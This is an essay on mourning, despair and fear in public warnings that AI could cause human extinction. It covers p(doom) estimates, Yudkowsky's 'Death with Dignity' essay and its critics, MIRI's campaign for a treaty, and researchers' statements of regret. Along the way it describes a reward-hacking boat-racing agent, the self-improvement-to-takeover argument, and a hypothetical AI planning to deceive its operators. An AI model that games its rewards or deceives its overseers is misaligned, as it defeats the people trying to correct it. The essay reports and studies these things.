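# Grief, Despair and Mourning in Warnings of Human Extinction from AI

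## What counts as grief, despair and mourning language about AI?

Mourning language about artificial intelligence (AI) applies words and rituals normally used for the dead or dying, such as epitaphs and farewells, to humanity's future. It comes from a fairly small group of people who think AI will probably, or almost surely, kill everyone. Most of them are researchers or writers who have followed the technology for years. They are also advocates, in that they speak publicly, some only once or twice, to change what others believe or do about catastrophic risk from AI. Many other advocates share the worry but avoid mourning language, and only give a probability or admit that they are frightened.

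### Why some researchers expect extinction

The worry starts with how companies build AI. Engineers train a modern system by rewarding some results over others, and then test what they have, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing something. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Researchers had trained it to play a boat-racing video game for points. The boat never finished the race. It drove through a high-score barrel, turned hard, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again, over and over. The researchers wanted the boat to race, but they had rewarded it for scoring points. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from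 it, including in situations its trainers did not foresee.

A burning boat in a game harms nobody, so the argument that AI could cause human extinction needs three more steps, which *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. First, AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve their successors, and each generation speeds up the next (an "intelligence explosion"). Second, this produces superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Third, if its goals differ from ours, people are either an obstacle to it or irrelevant, and they can neither outwit it nor switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, adds that nobody gets a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need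 to Shut it All Down* (2023), an essay for TIME, that this failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for a powerful system that could do one great and useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods are not on course to achieve even that.

El Louadi rejects the argument. He found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction in the record from 2023 to 2025. That record is now a year old, and self-improvement, the first step in the argument, looks less speculative than it did. Clark was already describing "AI that improves bits of the next AI" in October 2025, and by September 2026 people at the leading companies were telling reporters that they expected models to improve themselves soon.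 The last step, from a capable system with the wrong goals to the death of everyone, still rests on argument because nobody would survive to confirm it. This is a large part of why informed people disagree so much.

### What p(doom) does and does not state

Advocates often summarize their view as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term has spread well beyond online forums. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a meeting on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom), MIRI (2024) reported.

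A probability given in these warnings is a degree of belief. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so speakers estimate it by weighing arguments, and two careful people can weigh them very differently. The probability also means little unless the speaker specifies the event and time span. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 25 percent, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that figure as the chance of catastrophic consequences that include severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as a loss of human control. The two figures can't be compared directly because they cover different events and Hubinger gave only a lower limit.

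Speakers often drop the condition, too. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." He was calling extinction almost certain, rather than just a serious risk, if we "do this", and he was writing to persuade governments not to. Someone who repeats only "we are all going to die" turns his warning into an unconditional prediction.

A person's p(doom) doesn't measure how they feel. Someone who gives a figure of 10 percent may be more distressed than someone who gives 90 percent.

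### Four kinds of utterance

Listeners tend to hear all talk of AI and extinction as one thing, "doom". It helps to pull four kinds of utterance apart.

- A statement of odds gives a probability for an event. Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" is one.
- A report of feeling describes the speaker's own state. "I am also deeply afraid," Clark told a conference in Berkeley in October 2025.
- Advice on how to feel recommends an emotional attitude to the listener. "Don't get your hopes up," Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022, in an essay on helping humanity to "die with dignity".
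- Mourning language proper speaks of humanity as if it were dying or dead. In the same essay Yudkowsky weighed which efforts would look better "on our tombstone". In TIME, a year later, he wrote of the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she will not get the chance to grow up.

A stated probability of extinction can be badly out of line with the evidence. A report of fear can hardly be false in that way, though the speaker may exaggerate the fear or feel more of it than the danger warrants. Advice can be poor even when the forecast behind it is right. Mourning language is the hardest to check because it presupposes the loss. A listener who would ask for reasons on hearing "99 percent" may never think to ask for them when the same belief is expressed as an epitaph for humanity.

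Real statements mix these kinds of language. Clark said in the same talk that he was an optimist about aligning AI. He also urged his colleagues to admit that they felt anxious, excited and worried, moving from reporting feelings to giving advice within a few sentences. The story of the lost tooth records a real parent's grief, but Yudkowsky also used it to argue that a proposed six-month halt to AI training was far too small a request.

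Mourning can also be part of a ceremony. *Dying Outside Part 2* is a speech for the Secular Solstice, a midwinter ceremony of songs and readings that began among rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's writing. The speaker tells the story of Hal Finney, a programmer who died in 2014 and had arranged for a company to freeze his body in the hope of revival. The speaker then turns to the year when "a lot of people started talking about death with dignity". Finney's chance of revival was 6 percent on a prediction market, but the speaker still looked forward to the party.

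### Grief, despair, resignation and fear

Fear is a response to a danger that may still pass, so Clark could be deeply afraid and hopeful in one speech without contradicting himself. Grief is a response to loss. Since human extinction has not happened, grief about it is better called anticipatory grief, which families of the terminally ill know well. Despair is the loss of hope that a wanted outcome is still possible. Resignation means ceasing to try because one considers the outcome settled.

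People can come close to despair and still keep working, as MIRI's history shows. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They gave up the plan and looked for another. By January 2024 MIRI had settled on lobbying and public outreach. Its chief executive wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that MIRI was expanding them because every other plan seemed even less likely to work. He also mentioned "a glimmer of hope", so this was not quite complete despair.

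*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds*, a short forum post, lists three options for people who cannot stay motivated to work towards a goal they expect to miss. They can change their psychology, which is ideal but rarely succeeds. They can persuade themselves that survival is likely after all, which the post dryly calls "hope". Or they can change their goal from survival itself to raising the log odds of survival through their actions. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. On that scale, a small improvement to a tiny chance still counts as progress, so people with this goal can feel their work is going well even while they expect everyone to die.

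Outright resignation rarely appears in public statements, but that is weak evidence that it is rare, because people who have stopped trying have little reason to publish essays. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would silently discourage people from even attempting the research.

Reporters also sometimes fail to distinguish warnings from fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025) described a mood tilting towards "a sort of fatalism" and quoted Soares: "We've run out of time". But Soares was speaking of technical safeguards, and he was still raising the alarm, which suggests he thought the outcome could be changed.

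### From private gloom to viral warnings

Before 2022, people talked this way mostly among colleagues. In September 2021, in an invitation-only online chat whose transcript MIRI later published, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. In his April 2022 essay, which reached many more readers, he repeated this judgement and gave it a slogan.

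In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the audience became the general public. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February, and his March essay in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. That spring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, without giving odds or expressing grief.

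MIRI turned to campaigning in 2024, when it put policy and communications ahead of research. In April 2025 a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems become all-powerful and then wipe out humanity. In September Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile published that month, the reporter recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent.

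On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger and another senior Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Critics replied that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it reckless to ignore them.

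Coxon claimed that AI *could* kill everyone, and that colleagues say in private that they are afraid. Although this claim contains no mourning language, Fortune's reporter felt that posts of this sort leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". This is only one journalist's impression, but it suggests that a warning can distress people without expressing mourning.

### The existential mood

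Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about extinction, offers a partial explanation for why so many people listened. In *Human Extinction* (2024), Torres introduced the term "existential mood" for a public mood that arises from the answers people in a given period take for granted about human extinction. These answers concern whether extinction is possible, whether it is likely and becoming likelier, whether it could happen soon, and whether it is inevitable in the long run. Few people work through these questions themselves, and most absorb the answers from the culture around them.

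For most of Western history, people did not believe that humanity could disappear permanently. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought that floods periodically wipe out all human life, but that humans always return. Christianity then made even a temporary disappearance almost unthinkable, since humanity had a part to play in God's plan. This changed in the nineteenth century, as religious belief weakened and physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the sun would one day burn out and leave the earth frozen. Torres's article for Salon, *We're all gonna die!* (2023), describes the later shifts. In the 1950s an American hydrogen bomb test turned out two and a half times stronger than planned and scattered fallout around the globe, and people realised that humanity could destroy itself within their lifetimes. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed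 the dinosaurs, which ended the belief that nature was safe. Torres describes the present mood as a sense that "the worst is yet to come".

Bertrand Russell wrote an elegy about one of these endings and a warning about another. In 1903 he lamented that all human achievement must be buried under "the debris of a universe in ruins", which was certain to happen but unimaginably remote. In December 1954 he warned radio listeners of "universal death" if nations used many hydrogen bombs, a danger that was close but avoidable. The claim that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction combines the certainty of the first ending with the closeness of the second. Anyone who believes it has reason both to mourn and to raise the alarm, which may be why mourning and alarm so often appear in the same paragraph.

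According to Torres (2026), advocates in 2023 did not have to persuade the public that humanity could end, or that its own inventions might end it. In one survey that Torres cites, 55 percent of respondents were already somewhat or very worried that advanced AI could threaten the human race. Funeral language was already in use too. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* takes its title from a political scientist's reply when he was asked, in about 2017, how he was doing.

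The idea is limited because Torres builds it mainly from what philosophers, scientists and novelists wrote, and because it explains why people were ready to listen better than why they began to listen when they did. MIRI explains the timing more simply, saying that ChatGPT came out and the public proved more receptive than MIRI had expected. Not everyone shares the mood, either. When researchers asked experts in 2026 how people could stay resilient in an age of AI, one objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist (Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, 2026).

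Advocates and their critics disagree about whether voicing despair is honest testimony, in which advocates share what they believe and feel as a reason for others to believe it, or emotional pressure, which uses feeling to bypass the listener's judgement. They also disagree about what advocates owe their listeners, especially those who are young or already anxious.

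## What does "death with dignity" propose, and how did its readers answer?

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an essay to an online forum popular with rationalists. Its title announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky tells people to keep working, although the phrase sounds like advice to accept the end quietly. More than half of the essay is a conversation with an imaginary reader, in which he rejects most of what the slogan seems to recommend.

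### A goal for people who expect to fail

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that humanity won't solve alignment and won't even try very hard. He illustrates it with the work of Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what goes on inside AI systems. He imagines that this work goes as well as he thinks it can, and somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, notices signs that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows, because people can spot such a plan without knowing how to build a system that won't have one. The signs aren't conclusive and competitors are close behind, so the project goes ahead. He adds that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later.

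Yudkowsky asserts most of this without arguing for it. His long list of reasons, *AGI Ruin*, came out two months later, and the April essay offers little to persuade a reader who doubts the premise. He is writing mainly for people who already accept it and whose problem is staying motivated. Most people need to feel that their work makes some difference, but doubling a chance of survival that is close to nothing leaves it close to nothing, or as he puts it, takes it "from 0% to 0%". Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives may then stop trying, even though trying is still the best thing they can do.

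He proposes a different emotional goal, which is to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it would have without one's help. The least dignified ending is one that nobody sees coming. It is a little better if researchers try to build a warning system but run out of time to adapt it to the newest AI, and better again if they succeed but managers hear the warning and continue for reasons that sound sensible. It would be more dignified still if the leading companies really stopped and some other company then went ahead. Everyone dies in all of these scenarios, but people can tell which are more dignified and can start working toward a better one today.

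Yudkowsky also gives a practical reason, which he calls the real subtext. He might be wrong about something basic in a way that makes the problem easier, and the work that earns dignity would also prepare people to take advantage of that. He had said much the same in the private chat of 2021, where he suggested that preparing for "an unknown miracle" probably looks like trying to die with more dignity. A miracle here is a happy surprise that his picture of the world doesn't predict, and he warns readers not to count on one. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket usually blows up sooner and rarely flies better than they planned.

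### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the log odds in bits are log2(p/(1 − p)). A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, or 0 bits, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999, or about −10 bits. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. When p is tiny, doubling p also adds almost exactly one bit, because 1 − p stays close to 1.

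| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.8% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Going from 0.1% to 0.2% earns as much dignity as going from 50% to 66.7%, though the second improvement adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival. Measuring dignity in log odds can therefore encourage people when the chance of survival is very low. Readers of Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to the essay, disagreed about whether this helps. One suggested that people may find it easier to care about removing a zero from a tiny chance than about raising it by a tiny amount. Another complained that "log odds" makes a simple idea harder to understand.

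If people start from one fixed chance of survival, measuring progress in log odds changes how the choice feels but not what they should do. Log odds go up whenever the probability goes up, so the project that leads to the highest chance of survival also adds the most bits.

The two measures can rank projects differently when people are unsure of the starting chance of survival. Suppose someone thinks humanity's chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. Project A helps only in the 0.1% world, where it raises the chance to 0.8%. Project B helps only in the 50% world, where it raises the chance to 66.7%. Each project has an even chance of helping, so A gains 1.5 bits on average and B gains 0.5. But A adds only 0.35 percentage points to the average chance of survival, while B adds 8.3. Someone trying to gain the most bits would choose A, even though B improves the chance of survival by more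 than twenty times as much.

Averaging the two chances first and then taking the logarithm avoids the mistake. The overall chance then starts at about 25%, and Project A adds 0.03 bits while Project B adds 0.58, so B is better on both measures. Yudkowsky probably has this method in mind, since he writes of humanity's log odds as if they were one number. But someone who pictures only the gloomiest world, and feels proud of each bit earned there, is likely to choose A. A commenter on Ladish's reply raised the related worry that the log-odds approach may not fit expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.

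Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when the chance of survival looked like about 50%, and burned himself out to some degree, because effort changes the outcome most at those odds. A small gain in log odds at 50% raises the chance of survival about 250 times as much as the same gain at 0.1%. So he seems to set how hard he works by the probability of survival rather than by bits of dignity. He seems to use dignity as a reason to keep working at all, which is safer than using it to choose projects.

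The imaginary reader then asks whether everyone would survive if enough people each contributed a few bits. In principle they would, because about ten bits would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 50%. But Yudkowsky expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, followed by more bad news and then extinction.

### What he tells people not to do

Yudkowsky despairs, or comes very close to it, but he isn't resigned. His imaginary reader first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he answers, because that wouldn't raise the odds of survival. He admits that he is taking some time off and trying a little less hard, but says that anyone who fights longer dies with more dignity. He doesn't ask people to stop minding, either. He regrets his planet's death and thinks it beneath him to pretend otherwise.

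The reader then offers a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, and asks why not act as though it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it fails. The argument has some force. A football team that is a goal down with a minute left should send everyone forward, because caution can't save the match. Yudkowsky replies that people rarely make such an assumption only once. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they assume it away because they are doomed if it is true. After three such assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being right, they are planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being the real one. He also thinks that in a field this new, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none, and that such schemes take people and money away from saner efforts.

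*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, another version of the short forum post about staying motivated, adds a reason to change one's goals before one's beliefs. Because beliefs are connected, people who force themselves to believe one unlikely thing will start to get other things wrong too. Changing a goal should do less damage, though the choice between Projects A and B shows that it can still do some.

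Yudkowsky says that running through the streets wailing isn't very dignified, and that anyone who must break down should do it in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. He worries that if the public associates the belief that AI will kill everyone with people who can't control their emotions, those who hold it will be in a worse position to act on an unexpected hope. This advice is awkward in an essay that repeatedly tells its readers they are all going to die. Frightened readers may not see the difference he presumably sees between saying so calmly and screaming it.

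In the longest exchange, the reader wonders whether it would be kinder, or at least more useful, to lie and tell people that everything is fine. Yudkowsky refuses, arguing that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they won't be able to organise anything when a real opportunity comes. One forum reader added that AI companies also hear the comforting claim that alignment is easy, and may conclude that somebody else is handling the problem.

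Yudkowsky compares the reader's increasingly clever reasons for breaking the rules to robbing a bank to help the poor. People who find that plan attractive consider the money but ignore the robbery's other consequences. He adds that his ethics are not for sale "at the price point of failure". He thinks no outrageous act would actually save the world, so he has no reason to commit one. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* similarly warns that an unusual plan that looks bad to a lot of people probably is bad. But restraint that depends on expecting failure is only partly reassuring, because it would weaken just when somebody began to think that an outrageous plan might work.

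Finally, the reader asks whether it is wise to speak so plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation". Yudkowsky replies that he tried for some time not to panic people, which worked no better than the other things he had tried, and that no plans remain for panic to disrupt. He also believes that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger. He accepts that some listeners may do unhelpful things, but he says very little about how such talk might affect the listeners themselves, and the essay did distress some of them.

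### The April Fool's question

At the end, the imaginary reader notices the date and asks if all this is a joke. "Why, of course!" says Yudkowsky, who then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters became that desperate. The reader is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which version to believe. Yudkowsky answers that the reader should find out what is true and let nothing else influence the decision. When the reader still wants somebody to just tell them, he mentions that many serious people think there are thirty years left, and wishes the reader a pleasant time.

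Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications, later explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest stated Yudkowsky's real views, although figures such as "0%" were not meant precisely. Ladish had also heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days of the year. Bensinger pointed out that a way of staying motivated can't really be an organisation's strategy. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't tell its researchers how to think or feel about the odds, on which they disagreed widely.

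One reader told Bensinger that the confusion was unsurprising, since the essay contains jokes about which of its parts are jokes. The reader also said that some people in the field felt abandoned, because Yudkowsky had told them their approaches would fail and they couldn't tell what he wanted them to do next. Bensinger gave some suggestions that were missing from the essay and might have helped them, such as finding ways to understand what happens inside AI systems and building skilled teams that could act quickly if something promising appeared.

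The joke is arguably kind. People who can't bear to believe that everyone will die can take the post as a joke because it is dated April Fools' Day, and stop reading without anyone arguing with them. Good doctors give patients a similar choice when they ask how much they want to know.

A good doctor, however, wouldn't tell a patient who asks "is it true?" that only the patient can decide. Yudkowsky does almost exactly that, a few paragraphs after telling people never to deceive others for their own comfort. He says he is leaving an "easy line of retreat" for "story-antagonists", the people whose panic might get in the way, so the joke protects his side's plans as much as it protects their feelings. Most people who read to the end will see that he is serious, which limits the harm but also means that the joke comforts hardly anyone. It is more evasive than kind, because an anxious reader who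 sincerely wants to know whether he means it gets no straight answer from him. Bensinger gave one in his comment, which many of the essay's readers will never have seen.

### Refusals and rival slogans

The essay drew more than 500 comments. One, from a user called AI_WAIFU, opened with an expletive and rejected the whole idea. AI_WAIFU wrote that adopting dignity as the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU expected to fight much harder for a wonderful future than for dignity, and didn't want to survive and then remember having settled for less. AI_WAIFU proposed thinking carefully, making a plan and getting to work instead.

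The two sides disagree about motivation, and could accept the same p(doom). A colleague of Yudkowsky's who liked both pieces thought Yudkowsky's guards against people losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU's against people losing their drive. The colleague advised people to try both attitudes and keep whichever works. The thread offers some support for that advice. One reader said the essay had finally convinced them to work on alignment, while another expected it to demotivate a good many people. These are individual impressions, and nobody counted how many readers reacted each way.

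AI_WAIFU is wrong about what the essay recommends, since Yudkowsky rules out giving up in his first answer. But the complaint is hard to dismiss as a report of how the slogan feels, because Yudkowsky proposed the slogan for how it feels. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout. The odds would be just as grim and the log odds would still measure progress, but the mood would be quite different. If that is right, the forecast didn't require the gloom, which came from Yudkowsky's choice of words.

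Ladish made the most developed counter-proposal. A good player who is losing badly at *Magic: The Gathering*, a trading-card game, works out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. Playing safe to limit the damage can be tempting, but it usually just means losing more slowly. Ladish wanted people to treat AI in the same way. He considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but with connotations of playing instead of dying. If people can't see any outs, their job is to look for some, such as new approaches to alignment or policies that would buy time.

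Ladish thought the difference in mood had consequences. The day before, a "leading alignment researcher" had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Ladish thought the effect was real but said he didn't know how large it was. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, but so few people were working on the problem in 2022 that it would matter if even one of the best lost motivation.

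Joe Collman replied that card players know all their outs, whereas people facing AI know only the ones they have thought of. Someone convinced that a single desperate plan can save the world may pursue it and unknowingly wreck several better chances. Collman guessed that this was why Yudkowsky had chosen "dignity", a word that suggests caution. Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and don't work. A commenter objected that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a slogan could inspire many good plans and still do harm overall if it inspired a few terrible ones. Ladish agreed that the worry was legitimate but said that people drawn to such plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground was badly executed but still killed more than a dozen people.

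Another commenter noticed that the card game leaves out the downsides of acting. A player loses nothing by trying a long shot, since any win is better than any loss. In life, a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, but not if it improved them by 0.02. Counting in bits doesn't solve this, because raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.03% adds only 0.02 points but counts for about 1.6 bits, more than raising it from 50% to 66.7%. The restraint in Yudkowsky's version comes from his long argument against lying and breaking rules, which isn't part of the slogan.

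That weakness matters more because the phrase already had a meaning. When Ladish searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. In ordinary use the phrase means accepting death and no longer fighting it, which Yudkowsky calls ridiculous. His defenders understood it differently. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* compares his advice to soldiers who face awful odds and resolve to fight to their last breath, without persuading themselves that a miracle will save them. One of Ladish's commenters agreed that Yudkowsky probably meant this, suggested "die fighting with dignity" as a slight improvement, and thought it pointless to argue about what the original phrase means. At least one forum user took the medical sense seriously and proposed "civilizational hospice", to begin once nobody could delay the end any longer.

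This is the strongest of the complaints because it applies to readers of any temperament. Anyone who hears only "death with dignity", without the thousands of words that followed, will probably misunderstand it. AI_WAIFU's refusal depends on temperament, and so, in part, does Ladish's preference for a card-game metaphor.

A commenter on Ladish's reply proposed using each idea at a different time. The commenter had gone through "a period of mourning and acceptance" in October 2017 and thought it was important, but didn't want to stay in that frame of mind hour by hour while working. They guessed that many people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings would work better from day to day by thinking about outs.

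### From dignity to a treaty

In the essay, Yudkowsky had said that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because if two companies were persuaded to stop, a third would carry on. MIRI later turned to campaigning to try to stop all of them at once. It wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

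MIRI's hope had moved from research to politics, but it was still not very large. In its January 2024 update, MIRI still held to two of the essay's rules, that it would be a mistake to give up or to pile up optimistic assumptions. Some people thought it had lost faith in research too early. One reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, and argued that a problem can look hopeless because everyone working on it shares the same wrong idea. Physicists, for example, once spent decades searching for the ether, a substance they believed light must travel through, until Einstein showed that they could do without it.

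In May 2024 MIRI, whose communications team had begun the year with two people, published a plan for persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its staff had rejected well-meaning advice to be more diplomatic. They wrote that plenty of other organisations were already bargaining and building coalitions, and that many people in those organisations privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. They also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a softened message would never persuade governments to take such drastic measures.

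The plan included a short book for the general public, which became Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are almost sure that superintelligence would cause human extinction, but the title begins with "if" because they believe nobody has to build it. They propose an international authority to monitor all the computing power that could train stronger systems. Nobody could own even nine of the best AI chips of 2024 without being monitored. The treaty powers would have to be ready to destroy any data centre that a country outside the treaty built to push AI further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) calls the book "a message of hope", because people can still choose a different path. Mowshowitz would add "probably" to the title, and he isn't yet convinced that a ban is the only way to avoid extinction.

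The book's final chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". *AI Ethics*, a review from the University of Texas project Ethics Unwrapped, finds Yudkowsky and Soares more optimistic about delaying superintelligence than its reviewers are. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, by a lay reader from Spain, gives nearly the opposite impression. This reader noted that the last chapter urges politicians, journalists and citizens to act, but still felt that the message was "we are doomed", because Yudkowsky and Soares must know that governments won't do what they ask. The reviewers differ mainly over how hopeful the two are about a treaty. The book is a call to action for someone who thinks governments might sign one, but someone who considers a treaty impossible is left to conclude that superintelligence will be built and everyone will die, which is roughly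 the premise of the 2022 essay.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for action. On the book's website, in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they invite people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty if 100,000 others do the same. By May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about one percent of the target. "We've done it before, and we can do it again," they write, referring to countries giving up the largest nuclear warheads and some biological weapons. Only a year before the book came out, MIRI had decided to leave protests to others.

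Their reasons for speaking plainly have changed too. In 2022 Yudkowsky was willing to risk a panic because he had no plans left that a panic could spoil. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that frankness works. He describes dinners where guests "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists who might use it, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes everybody out. These conversations went well for Soares's side, so they are weak evidence of how officials in general react. But he is plainly trying to win, and Yudkowsky had told readers of his essay not to set their hearts on winning.

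Yudkowsky still writes about dignity. Soares and Yudkowsky say in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?* that they aren't paying into retirement accounts, though they have enough money that this reveals little. They add that living "in the shadow of annihilation" needn't stop anyone from fighting it or living fully. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, from December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that going insane because the world is ending would be a boring cliché and "beneath my dignity". He is using the word here for a standard for his own behaviour, whereas in 2022 he used it for a measure of humanity's chances. He wants a treaty from everyone else.

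## What have prominent researchers said in public about their own grief and fear?

Yudkowsky had expected disaster for years before many people listened. In 2023, scientists who had spent their careers building AI also began to describe their sadness and fear in public. By late 2026, researchers who still worked at the leading companies were warning of extinction under their own names. Almost all of them gave much lower odds than Yudkowsky or gave no estimate.

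### Regret and sadness in 2023

The cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* released an interview with Yudkowsky on 20 February 2023, which the hosts titled "We're All Gonna Die". Yudkowsky thought the chatbots of the day couldn't end the world by themselves, but that the money going into AI would eventually produce something that could. "We are hearing the last winds start to blow," he said, combining the language of mourning with a claim of near-certainty. In TIME five weeks later, he described the story of the lost tooth as part of the "insider conversation", meaning that people working on the problem were already grieving among themselves. He has since written more calmly about his own state of mind, but he hasn't raised his estimate of humanity's chances.

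Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks helped make those chatbots possible. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger, and told The New York Times that he consoled himself "with the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The reporter also wrote that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, which is the better-known statement but is a paraphrase.

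After winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024, Hinton explained what sort of regret he meant. He distinguished guilt over doing something he knew was wrong from regret over a choice he would make again but that might turn out badly, and said he felt only the second. He still held this view when Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, asked whether he had helped push humanity into danger. He said that things might have come a week or two later without him, "so I don't feel that guilty."

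Hinton's regret about the past is milder than people often assume, and he has found the future harder to face. In a podcast interview in June 2025, he said he had not come to terms emotionally with what superintelligence could do to his children's future. He was 77 and didn't expect to live to see the worst of it. This is close to anticipatory grief, although he doesn't treat the loss as certain.

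Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told the BBC at the end of May 2023 that the situation was emotionally hard for people inside the field. "You could say I feel lost," he said, adding that "you have to keep going". That August he wrote a blog post about the psychology of researchers who face catastrophic risks from their own work. He asked why he had not taken the danger seriously sooner, when he had known the arguments for years, and answered partly that people want to feel good about what they do. A researcher who accepts the danger may have to think less of decades of their own effort, which gives them a motive to find the arguments weak.

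Bengio has kept working on AI safety. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to design AI systems that are safe by construction. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted for most of his career that machines would soon think as people do. In an interview in the summer of 2023, he described his shock at the collapse of some of his core beliefs. He said the progress of AI "overwhelms me and depresses me" in a way that nothing had for a very long time, and that he thought about it practically every day. He feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity and leave it "in the dust". He said it was conceivable, but not clear, that AI would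 also destroy humanity. An essay he published in The Atlantic that July was more angry than sad. He objected to people letting a chatbot write in their voice, after a reader had sent him an imitation of his prose.

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all described their feelings, and none of them called extinction nearly certain. Bengio had already lost confidence that his work was good for the world, and Hofstadter had lost a view of the human mind that he had defended for forty years. Both would have had reason to grieve even if there were no chance of extinction. Anyone who cites their distress as evidence of how likely extinction is will overstate what they said.

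### Two departures from Anthropic

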